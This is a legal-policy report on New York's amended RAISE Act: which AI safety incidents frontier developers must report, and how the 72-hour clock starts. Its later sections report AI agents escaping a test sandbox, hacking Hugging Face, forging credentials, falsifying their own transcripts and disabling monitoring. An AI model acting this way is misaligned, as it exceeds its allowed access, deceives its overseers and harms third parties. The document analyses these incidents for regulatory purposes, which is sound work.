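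New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the printed text of S8828, has both triggers. The 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of a reportable incident on a Monday, and the company's lawyers formally confirm it on Friday. The deadline would be the following Monday under the memorandum's wording, but it would already have passed on Thursday under the bill's second trigger.

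It is unclear whether Hochul's staff left out the second trigger for brevity or because they understood the deal differently. The omission matters little now, because the memorandum is not part of the statute, but it explains why many summaries from December 2025 mention only the determination. One example is Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive Order*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, also mentions reasonable belief.

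The provision on modified models covers models changed by an unaffiliated third party, as often happens when the weights are public. Hochul wrote that a developer's incident report on such a model could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. Berman and Oberfield read this as a way for companies to qualify their liability, but Hochul's sentence is only about what the company knows. S8828 has no clause about describing those limits. It does let a developer amend its report when it learns more, and it lets a large frontier developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. The bill also doesn't prevent a company from writing in its report that it doesn't know how others changed the model.

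### Reactions to the deal

The technology industry mostly welcomed the outcome. Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". According to Andrews, OpenAI and Anthropic both told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company still preferred a single federal standard but that New York and California together were "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic had supported SB 53 before California enacted it.

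The sponsors presented the deal as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country" despite attempts by technology and venture capital companies to write their own rules. Bores claimed less, saying the negotiations had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, applauded both states' laws but called them "the starting point, not the finish line".

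Others thought that the Legislature had given up the main part of the bill. The Verge article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* described the result as a rewrite much more favourable to technology companies and noted that more than 150 parents had asked Hochul to sign the original bill. The San Francisco Public Press argued that the amendment turned an early-warning system into a way of documenting disasters after they happen. By its count, the provisions New York took from SB 53 are about 95% identical to California's text.

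The criticism is strongest on stolen weights, because a company can now wait until someone is hurt before reporting the theft. But it overstates the change in the text as a whole, because one of the four categories of critical safety incident requires no actual harm. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and it requires only a materially increased catastrophic risk. The sponsors reply correctly that they kept a faster deadline and added a regulator, but a faster deadline does not help with events that companies no longer have to report.

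Gounardes accepted part of the criticism. In January 2026 he told the San Francisco Public Press that he was "happy where we ended" but did not think the conversation was over. City & State's sources had expected Hochul to veto the bill if neither side compromised.

### Was the June 2025 text in force for eight days?

The signed text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, before the amendment that postponed it had become law.

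People involved knew about the 19 March deadline. The San Francisco Public Press reported in March that the original act would take effect if Hochul had not signed the amendment by then. Richling expected the Legislature to finish in time and wrote that otherwise "the entire New York State legislative apparatus" would not be doing its job correctly. A note by Alston & Bird from early 2026 also gave 19 March as the effective date and described the June version's reporting duty and fines as about to take effect. Berman and Oberfield had told readers to expect enforcement in the spring.

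The Legislature finished eight days before the deadline, when the Assembly passed the amendment on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. By this report's count, the June 2025 text was therefore in force for eight full days, from 19 to 26 March. Commentary on those eight days is hard to find. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert that the law firm Wiley published a week after the signing, gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect.

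The drafting of S8828 suggests that nobody planned for a gap. Its new reporting rules, and its repeal of the old ones, start on the same date as the 2025 statute, as if that statute had not yet started. Only the clause that changes that date took effect immediately. The natural reading is that the June text went out of force on 27 March and stays out until its repeal on 1 January 2027. A strict reader could object that a legislature cannot postpone a law that has already begun, so the June text remains in force until the repeal. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the amendment's obvious purpose.

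The gap could have mattered only to a large developer that learned of a safety incident in those few days. Developers had 72 hours to report, so a deadline could have passed before Hochul signed the amendment only if the developer learned of the incident by about 24 March. S8828 does not address whether the attorney general could still seek a penalty for a report missed in that time.

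## Under the amended law, who must report what, and when does the 72-hour clock start?

From 1 January 2027, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in DFS that the statute calls only "the office". The duty is in section 1422(3) of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) reproduces, and section 1420 defines its terms. The amended law covers more kinds of company than the June 2025 bill but makes fewer events reportable. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, almost certainly whichever comes first.

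### Who is a frontier developer

A frontier developer is any individual, company or other nongovernmental organization that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing that the developer has used or intends to use counts toward the threshold, so a company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer when training begins, perhaps months before the run passes 10^26. The June 2025 bill applied only to a developer that "has trained" a frontier model.

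The earlier start may have less effect than it seems to. A developer must report incidents that concern its frontier models, and section 1420 describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company whose half-trained model caused an injury could argue that the model was not yet a frontier model. The state could answer that the same section describes a person who has only begun training as training "a frontier model", so the term must include unfinished models. The state's reading fits the purpose of the change better, but the text is ambiguous.

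Companies that only use, license, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model are a harder case. An open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train is still a frontier model after another company adapts it, because the original training run counts toward its total. But the second company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, computing on that scale. A company that uses 10^24 operations to adapt an open model has probably not become one.

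The amended law also dropped the June 2025 bill's requirement that an ordinary frontier model cost more than $100 million to train. This matters more as computing gets cheaper. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second needs about 28 million hours to complete 10^26 of them. If such chips rented for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $56 million, so the amended law would cover the model but the June 2025 bill would not have.

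The amended law has no equivalent of the June 2025 bill's clause under which a company that bought all the rights in a frontier model took over the seller's duties. A buyer that has never trained a frontier model does not become a frontier developer by owning one. The seller remains a frontier developer, but it could argue that the model is no longer "its" frontier model. If the buyer then learns that the model has injured someone, it is unclear whether either company has to report the injury.

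The amended law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so it can cover a model that a company runs in the state but has not released. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York for academic research, whereas the June 2025 bill exempted accredited institutions without specifying a location. It also exempts Empire AI, the state-backed research computing consortium.

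### The $500 million line does not limit the duty to report

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company's revenue puts the combined total above $500 million. A company's status can change from year to year. For reports due in 2027, it depends on 2026 revenue.

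Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, "regardless of annual revenue", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A startup that had trained a frontier model but sold nothing would have the same 72-hour deadline as Google. Large frontier developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and registering with DIGIT. Davis Polk, another law firm, draws the same distinction between the duties of all frontier developers and those of large ones. Penalties do depend on revenue, because the attorney general can seek them only from large frontier developers.

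Smaller frontier developers must also report safety incidents, though several summaries suggest otherwise. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a report on the state's registration portal, describes the whole law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis from before the amendment passed, gives the same limit. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a radio station's account of a September 2026 announcement, correctly lists incident reporting among the duties of large frontier developers, but a reader could easily conclude that smaller developers have no such duty.

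### Distilled models

The amended law dropped the June 2025 bill's clause on distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a frontier model or its output. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, and most developers distil models to avoid computing on that scale.

Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to distil its best model into a smaller one, which it sells to hospitals. If the company loses control of the smaller model and a patient dies, the amended law does not require the company to report the death, because the smaller model is not a frontier model, even if it performs almost as well as the original on the tasks that made the original dangerous. The June 2025 bill would have required a report if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

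The gap affects the largest companies as well as imitators. A company that has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, but it must report only incidents that concern its frontier models, and many of the models its customers use may be smaller. The Mondaq analysis still uses two conditions from the June 2025 bill, counting distilled models as frontier models and requiring a training cost above $100 million. Neither condition is in the law that takes effect in January.

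### Catastrophic risk

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, storage of, use of or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

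- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model and other software cause together if the model did not contribute materially. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, so a $5 billion drop in a company's stock after an accident with its model would not help make the accident catastrophic.

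This definition is wider than the June 2025 bill's "critical harm" in some ways and narrower in others. It lowers the threshold for victims from at least 100 to more than 50, counts evading control even without a crime, and drops the three-part test for harm that another person inflicts. But help with weapons must now be expert-level, and the amended law names four crimes and cyberattacks, where the bill covered any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a model acting alone had burned down property worth $1.5 billion, the fire would have met the older definition, because arson requires intent. Arson is not among the four crimes, so the fire would now count only if the model had also evaded control or carried out a cyberattack. The practical difference may be small, because a model that started a fire unprompted probably would have evaded control.

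The amended law does not define "cyberattack" or say when a model evades control. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, says in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies leave out risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. He thinks companies can concentrate on realistic outcomes without having to imagine the worst. That is reasonable for planning, but it also means the company that made a model is the first to judge how dangerous it is.

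### What counts as a critical safety incident

The amended law has four categories of critical safety incident. The table sets them beside the events that the June 2025 bill covered.

| Event | Safety incident (June 2025 bill) | Critical safety incident (amended law) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or gains access to model weights | Yes, with demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Only if death or bodily injury results |
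| Large-scale harm | Yes, if it is a known case of critical harm | Harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" |
| A model acts outside its developer's or user's control | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested, with the same evidence | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No separate category, but could count as autonomous behaviour or failed controls, with the same evidence | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it |
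| Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Yes, with the same evidence | Not listed |
| Unauthorized use of a model | Yes, with the same evidence | Not listed |

The largest change is to the rule on stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, the June 2025 bill would have required the developer to report the theft within three days of discovering it. Under the amended law, the developer has nothing to report until the theft leads to a death or an injury. By then the copy may have passed through several hands, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

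For incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control, the amended law requires "bodily injury" to one person, not serious injuries to 100 people, so a single broken arm is enough. Property damage alone is not. If a developer lost control of a model and it wiped $400 million of company records without hurting anyone, the loss-of-control category would not apply, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

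A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but an attack that carries that risk may harm fewer people. For example, a terrorist might use a model's expert advice to release a nerve agent that kills only 12 people because the wind changes. On one reading, the risk did not materialize, because the harm stayed below the threshold. On another, the risk materialized as the attack, and the 12 deaths resulted from it. It is unclear under the law which reading is correct, so a cautious developer would report the attack.

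Deception is the only category that does not require harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, and the developer must have noticed. A model that openly broke through a security barrier, or that deceived only a customer, would not count. The exception for tests is limited to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it would not cover a model that hid its actions during an ordinary coding test. The June 2025 bill had no exception for tests, so even an attempt during a test of deception could have been reportable.

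An incident in which a model nearly causes a disaster often fits none of the four categories. If a customer used a frontier model to design a biological weapon but police arrested them before anyone was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it under the amended law.

### When the 72 hours start

Section 1422(3)(a) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting "from a determination" that one has occurred or from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. A determination is a decision by the company, which can have facts that support a reasonable belief before making that decision.

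Suppose a developer learns on Monday at 09:00 that it has lost control of a frontier model and that a hospital patient has been hurt as a result. These facts are enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but the company's lawyers and engineers meet for two days and don't formally determine this until Wednesday at 09:00. The report is due on Thursday at 09:00 if the 72 hours start when the developer learns the facts, or on Saturday at 09:00 if they start at the formal determination.

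The word "or" allows two readings. A developer could argue that a report is on time if it meets either deadline, which would make a report on Friday legal. The stricter reading is that each event starts its own deadline and the developer must meet whichever comes first.

The stricter reading is much stronger. A company rarely decides that an incident has occurred before it has facts to support the belief, so if it could choose between the deadlines, it could almost always use the later one. The reasonable-belief trigger would then have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. A company could also postpone its determination for a month and still report on time, which is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's finding that timely reports are essential. In the example, the developer should treat Thursday as its deadline.

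The determination trigger is still useful because a formal determination has a date, while a company may dispute for months when its engineers knew enough to form a reasonable belief. Even if the attorney general could not prove that the facts were clear earlier, the company would still have to report within 72 hours of its determination.

Other reporting rules use one trigger or the other. DFS already requires financial companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to a note on Mondaq. A federal rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would start the 72 hours when an operator of critical infrastructure reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* reported in November 2026 that the rule had been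 awaiting White House approval since 1 October.

The table applies each trigger to the example as if the same event fell under every rule.

| Text | What starts the 72 hours | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 bill | Learning of the incident, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Thursday 09:00 |
| Governor's approval memorandum, December 2025 | A determination | Saturday 09:00 |
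| Amended law | A determination, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Thursday 09:00 on the stricter reading |
| DFS cybersecurity rule | A determination | Saturday 09:00 |
| Pending CIRCIA rule | A reasonable belief | Thursday 09:00 if the company formed the belief at once |

The June 2025 bill's first trigger for the 72-hour clock was "learning of" the incident. The amended law replaced it with a determination that an incident occurred. A company can postpone making a determination but not learning of an incident, so the amended law depends more on the reasonable-belief trigger than the bill did.

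The belief must also be that a *critical safety incident* has occurred, which means that every condition in the definition is met. For stolen weights, even the reasonable-belief trigger starts the clock only after a death or an injury. If thieves copy a model's weights on 3 March and the developer notices on 4 March, no deadline starts. If the police tell the developer on 10 June that the thieves used the copy in an attack that injured someone, the 72 hours start on 10 June.

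### What lawyers advise

National Law Review's November 2026 guide advises companies to assess the reasonable-belief trigger while they investigate, and not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. Staff should record when the company learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they made each decision. Those records could protect the company later, because what looks like an obvious warning after an injury may have looked like a software fault at the time. They could also count against the company by showing that it already knew enough to start the 72-hour clock.

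The amended law, like the June 2025 bill, does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, so an engineer's discovery might start the 72-hour clock. Vivek Mohan, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, told Cybersecurity Law Report that companies need internal procedures for telling sufficiently senior managers about incidents in time to report them. He called this a "day one" obligation.

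Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, predicted that companies may find 72 hours difficult because there is usually chaos while people work out why something went wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that companies set up procedures to distinguish technical bugs from critical safety incidents. For three of the four categories, this should be easier than under the June 2025 bill, because an injury or a disaster is a clearer sign than an increase in risk. Causation will often be the hard part, since a company may know within an hour that someone was hurt but need weeks to find out whether its model contributed.

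### The 24-hour rule

If a developer finds that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, Section 1422(3)(b) requires it to disclose the incident within 24 hours. The disclosure must go to an authority appropriate to the incident, which can be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. In the example above, if the developer also discovers at 09:00 on Monday that the model is still controlling equipment in other hospitals, it must alert an appropriate authority by 09:00 on Tuesday.

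That authority does not have to be DIGIT, whose main tasks are to collect and review reports. The police, a fire department or a health agency can send people to the scene. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the act describes the 24-hour rule for imminent risks as a shorter deadline for the same 72-hour report. That is wrong about the recipient and implies that an urgent incident needs only one report.

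It is less certain whether a developer that makes a 24-hour disclosure must also file a 72-hour report. The 72-hour rule opens with "Subject to paragraph (b)", which is the 24-hour rule. A developer could read this to mean that the 24-hour disclosure replaces the 72-hour report in urgent cases. But "subject to" normally settles conflicts between provisions, and these do not conflict, since a developer can call the police within 24 hours and still report to DIGIT within 72. The 24-hour rule also does not specify what a disclosure must contain. If it replaced the report, DIGIT might never receive an account of the most dangerous incidents, although it must review incident reports and publish an annual summary of them.

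Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, reports that, according to DIGIT's web page, the 24-hour notice is required in addition to the 72-hour report to the state. National Law Review also calls the 24-hour requirement separate. DIGIT's web page does not bind a court, but a developer that sends both will comply whether or not a court agrees with DIGIT.

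The 24-hour rule applies only after a critical safety incident has happened. If a developer learns that thieves plan to use stolen weights in an attack tomorrow, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt. The rule therefore does not clearly require the developer to give a warning that could prevent the harm. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

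The rule's closing words, "as required by law", are also unclear. They could mean that a developer must follow whatever procedure the law sets for contacting the authority, or that the duty applies only where another law already requires disclosure, in which case the rule would add almost nothing. The 24-hour clock also has a different trigger from the 72-hour one. It starts when the developer "discovers" the imminent risk, and the rule does not mention reasonable belief. A developer that strongly suspects an imminent risk has a weaker legal duty to hurry than one that is sure of it, which seems ill-suited to an emergency rule.

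### What a report must contain

Section 1422(1) requires DIGIT to set up a reporting mechanism that includes the three items from the June 2025 bill (the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description). The section also adds a fourth item, whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, which in effect means the developer's use of the model inside its own business. Developers often use their most capable models this way before releasing them, and the public can't see what happens during that use.

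The June 2025 bill specified what developers had to include in a disclosure. The amended law instead specifies what DIGIT's reporting mechanism must include, and members of the public can use the same mechanism. Section 1429 also lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including information from after an incident.

Developers do not have to identify the cause or estimate the damage in the first report. If they learn more later, they "may" file an amended report, but section 1422(3) does not require one or set a deadline. The 72-hour deadline is easier to meet because a company can report only what it knows by then. However, DIGIT might receive a two-sentence report about a serious accident and nothing more unless it asks.

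The amended law requires a developer to report incidents that concern "its" frontier models, but does not say whether an open model is still the original developer's after someone else has retrained it. The governor's approval memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced, refers to the report that a developer files in such a case, "if any". The phrase suggests that her office expected at least some such reports but did not want to commit to one for every modified model.

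A federal report could also replace the 72-hour report. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it would send DIGIT copies of its reports when it sent them to federal authorities. The CIRCIA rule also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in general, so it probably would not qualify.

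### Early warning or a flood of reports

Three of the four categories require actual harm, so the amended law gives the state less early warning than the June 2025 bill would have. Borgia defended the narrower definition because it gives companies "a bit more certainty". He pointed out that the June 2025 bill did not specify how large an increase in risk had to be. On a literal reading, even a very small increase would have made an incident reportable. A company facing a fine of up to $10 million would have had good reason to report anything doubtful, and the state might have had to look for the serious cases among many trivial ones.

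Business groups have made the same complaint about DFS before. In comments on proposed changes to the department's cybersecurity rule, the Chamber (2023) predicted that the notification triggers would lead companies to report too much and asked for a materiality threshold, a minimum level of seriousness. This is weak evidence about AI incidents because it is an opponent's prediction about a different law.

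A flood of reports is also less likely because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas the cybersecurity rule applies to a whole industry. If ten developers each filed one report a week, DIGIT would receive about 520 a year. Even a small office could read ten short statements a week, though investigating them would take more staff. The burden on the companies would be greater, since each would have to decide many borderline cases with lawyers present.

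Borgia objects to the unqualified word "increased." The amended law already addresses this objection for deceptive models, which companies must report only if they show a *materially* increased catastrophic risk. The Legislature could have applied the same words to stolen weights and failed controls. Companies would then still have had to report the theft of a model that can help people make weapons, but not a borrowed account or a brief software fault. Instead, the amended law requires them to report stolen weights only if there is an injury.

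The wording would still have left hard cases. Mohan considers it unclear how DFS will enforce vague standards, such as what qualifies as a reportable incident, and the word "materially" does not remove that problem. An injury is easier for both sides to recognize, but requiring one means the state learns of most dangers only after someone has been hurt. It can still use such reports to stop a continuing attack or prevent a second one.

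Every three months, large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. DFS guidance makes each summary due 30 days after the end of the calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. DIGIT could learn from a summary about a stolen model or a failed control months before anyone was hurt, if the company's assessment discussed it. But the assessments cover risks from the company's own use of its models, so they might not mention a theft by outsiders. Even if they did, DIGIT might not learn of a theft on 2 January until 30 April.

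## Would the AI incidents of 2026 have been reportable under each version?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The June 2025 bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The amended law probably would not, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small, although its category for deceptive models arguably covers the incident. In two other cases, Anthropic's models breached three organizations and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal. Both are less likely to have been reportable under the June 2025 bill, and on the known facts neither falls under the amended law.

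New York's law was not in force when these incidents happened, and no authority has ruled on how either New York definition applies to them. The classifications below are this report's own unless attributed to a named lawyer, scholar or official, and they assume the models were large enough to count as frontier models.

Both texts also require a model to have a connection to New York. Two OpenAI models took part in the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so it would be covered if New Yorkers could use it. The other model, which carried out most of the attack, was a research prototype used by only a few OpenAI staff. If OpenAI had built and run the prototype entirely in other states, New York law would have covered only Sol's part in the attack.

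### The three incidents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, with the safeguards used in its commercial products switched off. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

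Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

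Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* instead describes the models as breaking out of their test environments, a difference that matters for the classification.

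The third case is the least documented. An OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the California attorney general's allegation that agents gained access to government databases holding sensitive health information, but does not name a country.

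### Hugging Face under the June 2025 bill

The attack fell far short of the threshold for critical harm, but it fit two of the four kinds of event that could be safety incidents before anyone was harmed.

One was a frontier model autonomously doing something no user had requested. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit assigned pieces of software, but nobody had told them to attack another company. The researchers found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their tasks.

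The other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The barriers between the test environment and the internet failed, and so did human supervision. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the agents using an internal server to communicate and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

The remaining two kinds of event probably did not occur. The agents escaped, but the model weights apparently did not. The incident was also not unauthorized use of a model, because OpenAI's own staff had started the test.

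OpenAI would still have had to report the attack only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The company could have argued that the attack showed a weakness in one test environment, which it then repaired, and that its commercial products' safeguards would have caught the behaviour. But the bill also covered unreleased models, and critical harm included large-scale damage from a model acting alone in ways that would be criminal for a person. The July attack was that kind of conduct on a smaller scale. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack evidence that "highly capable AI agents are now able to work around technical controls". The word "now" makes it hard to argue that the risk had not increased, and the bill did not require a large increase.

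### Hugging Face under the amended law

Two of the amended law's four categories of incident require a death or bodily injury, one caused by unauthorized access to model weights and the other by loss of control of a model. OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days, but nobody was injured.

The category for harm from a catastrophic risk is a little less clear. The attack involved two of the listed kinds of conduct, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, but it did not cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, read the category as requiring harm that itself reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. On a looser reading, a smaller harm can be enough, but there would need to be evidence that the attack could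 have done damage on that scale.

That leaves the deception category. Arnold and Llerena find every element of it uncertain: whether the models deceived OpenAI, whether the exclusion for evaluations applies, and whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR largely answered that question in August, when it found that the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, the records OpenAI keeps of what each agent does. Agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though always on a small scale.

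OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and that grading a test is not monitoring. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had apparently not built that check. OpenAI's report also found that agents forged administrator credentials, which an internal OpenAI server accepted. This finding is harder to answer because forging credentials is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and it defeated a control.

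Arnold and Llerena expected the risk element to be the hardest to satisfy, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and this attack was far removed from mass injury or enormous damage. OpenAI's report strengthens the case for increased risk, since the agents went from controlling part of one Hugging Face server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. But the deception itself has to demonstrate the risk, and the falsified transcripts had little to do with the most dangerous part of the attack. The forged credentials come closer to demonstrating it, because they gave the agents control of OpenAI's own server. The attack probably doesn't qualify under this category because of the risk element, and a company could have defended a decision not to report it.

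The analysis took three researchers a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts and used AI agents to help read them. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the category, which is that a developer may have to know whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous the deception was, before it has to report, although reports are supposed to help people find out such things.

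### Was ExploitGym "designed to elicit this behavior"?

KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. New York's amended law has the same exclusion. Arnold and Llerena, however, consider it arguable that the deception took place outside such an evaluation, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skills on a specific task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

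Arnold and Llerena have the better reading, because "this behavior" refers to the words just before it, about a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A test of that behavior might tell a model that nobody is watching and record whether it disables a monitor. ExploitGym measures whether a model can attack the software it has been assigned. Deceiving OpenAI was an unwanted side effect, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended.

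The best argument for KQED's view is that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards and asked for hacking, so breaking through security was the point of the test. But that argument would stretch the exclusion to cover almost any deception that arose while a company was measuring a dangerous ability, which is when such deception is most likely to appear. The exclusion also mentions only evaluations, and some of the agents' earlier attempts to get around OpenAI's restrictions, in May, happened during training runs.

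OpenAI later reported, in early October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exclusion would not apply because these agents were in internal use. Suppressing alerts comes closer to subverting monitoring than anything in the Hugging Face attack, so this incident is a stronger candidate for the deception category, although OpenAI might still have disputed that the incident increased risk.

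### How California applied nearly the same categories

California's SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, and its four categories of incident are almost identical to New York's. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives SB 53 reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

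Snow's statement is the closest thing to an official reading of the categories, but it was an answer at a hearing, not a formal decision, and it concerned California's law. He also gave it 16 days before METR published its findings on the falsified transcripts, and the coverage does not explain which element he thought was missing.

Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic breaches or similar cases at Meta either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, also reported that none of these incidents had triggered the law. No official or company quoted in this coverage mentions a report to the Office of Emergency Services about any of them. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but KQED's account does not name the authorities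 or give a date. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This suggests that the company saw a gap in the law, although the proposal concerned monitoring, and the wording Engadget quotes does not mention reports to the state.

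California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the case is about public nuisance and unfair competition, not a failure to report. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, and his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Under the June 2025 bill, OpenAI would have had to decide whether each incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, and it might have sent the state dozens of reports. Under the amended law, it would not have had to report any incident that involved no injury, catastrophe or deception.

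### When the 72 hours would have ended

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before 20 July, and each discovery might have started the June 2025 bill's 72-hour reporting deadline. The table compares the deadline each discovery would have set, if it had been reportable, with the date of OpenAI's public announcement, 21 July.

| What OpenAI's staff learned | Date | End of 72 hours | Announcement on 21 July |
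|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 29 May | 53 days after |
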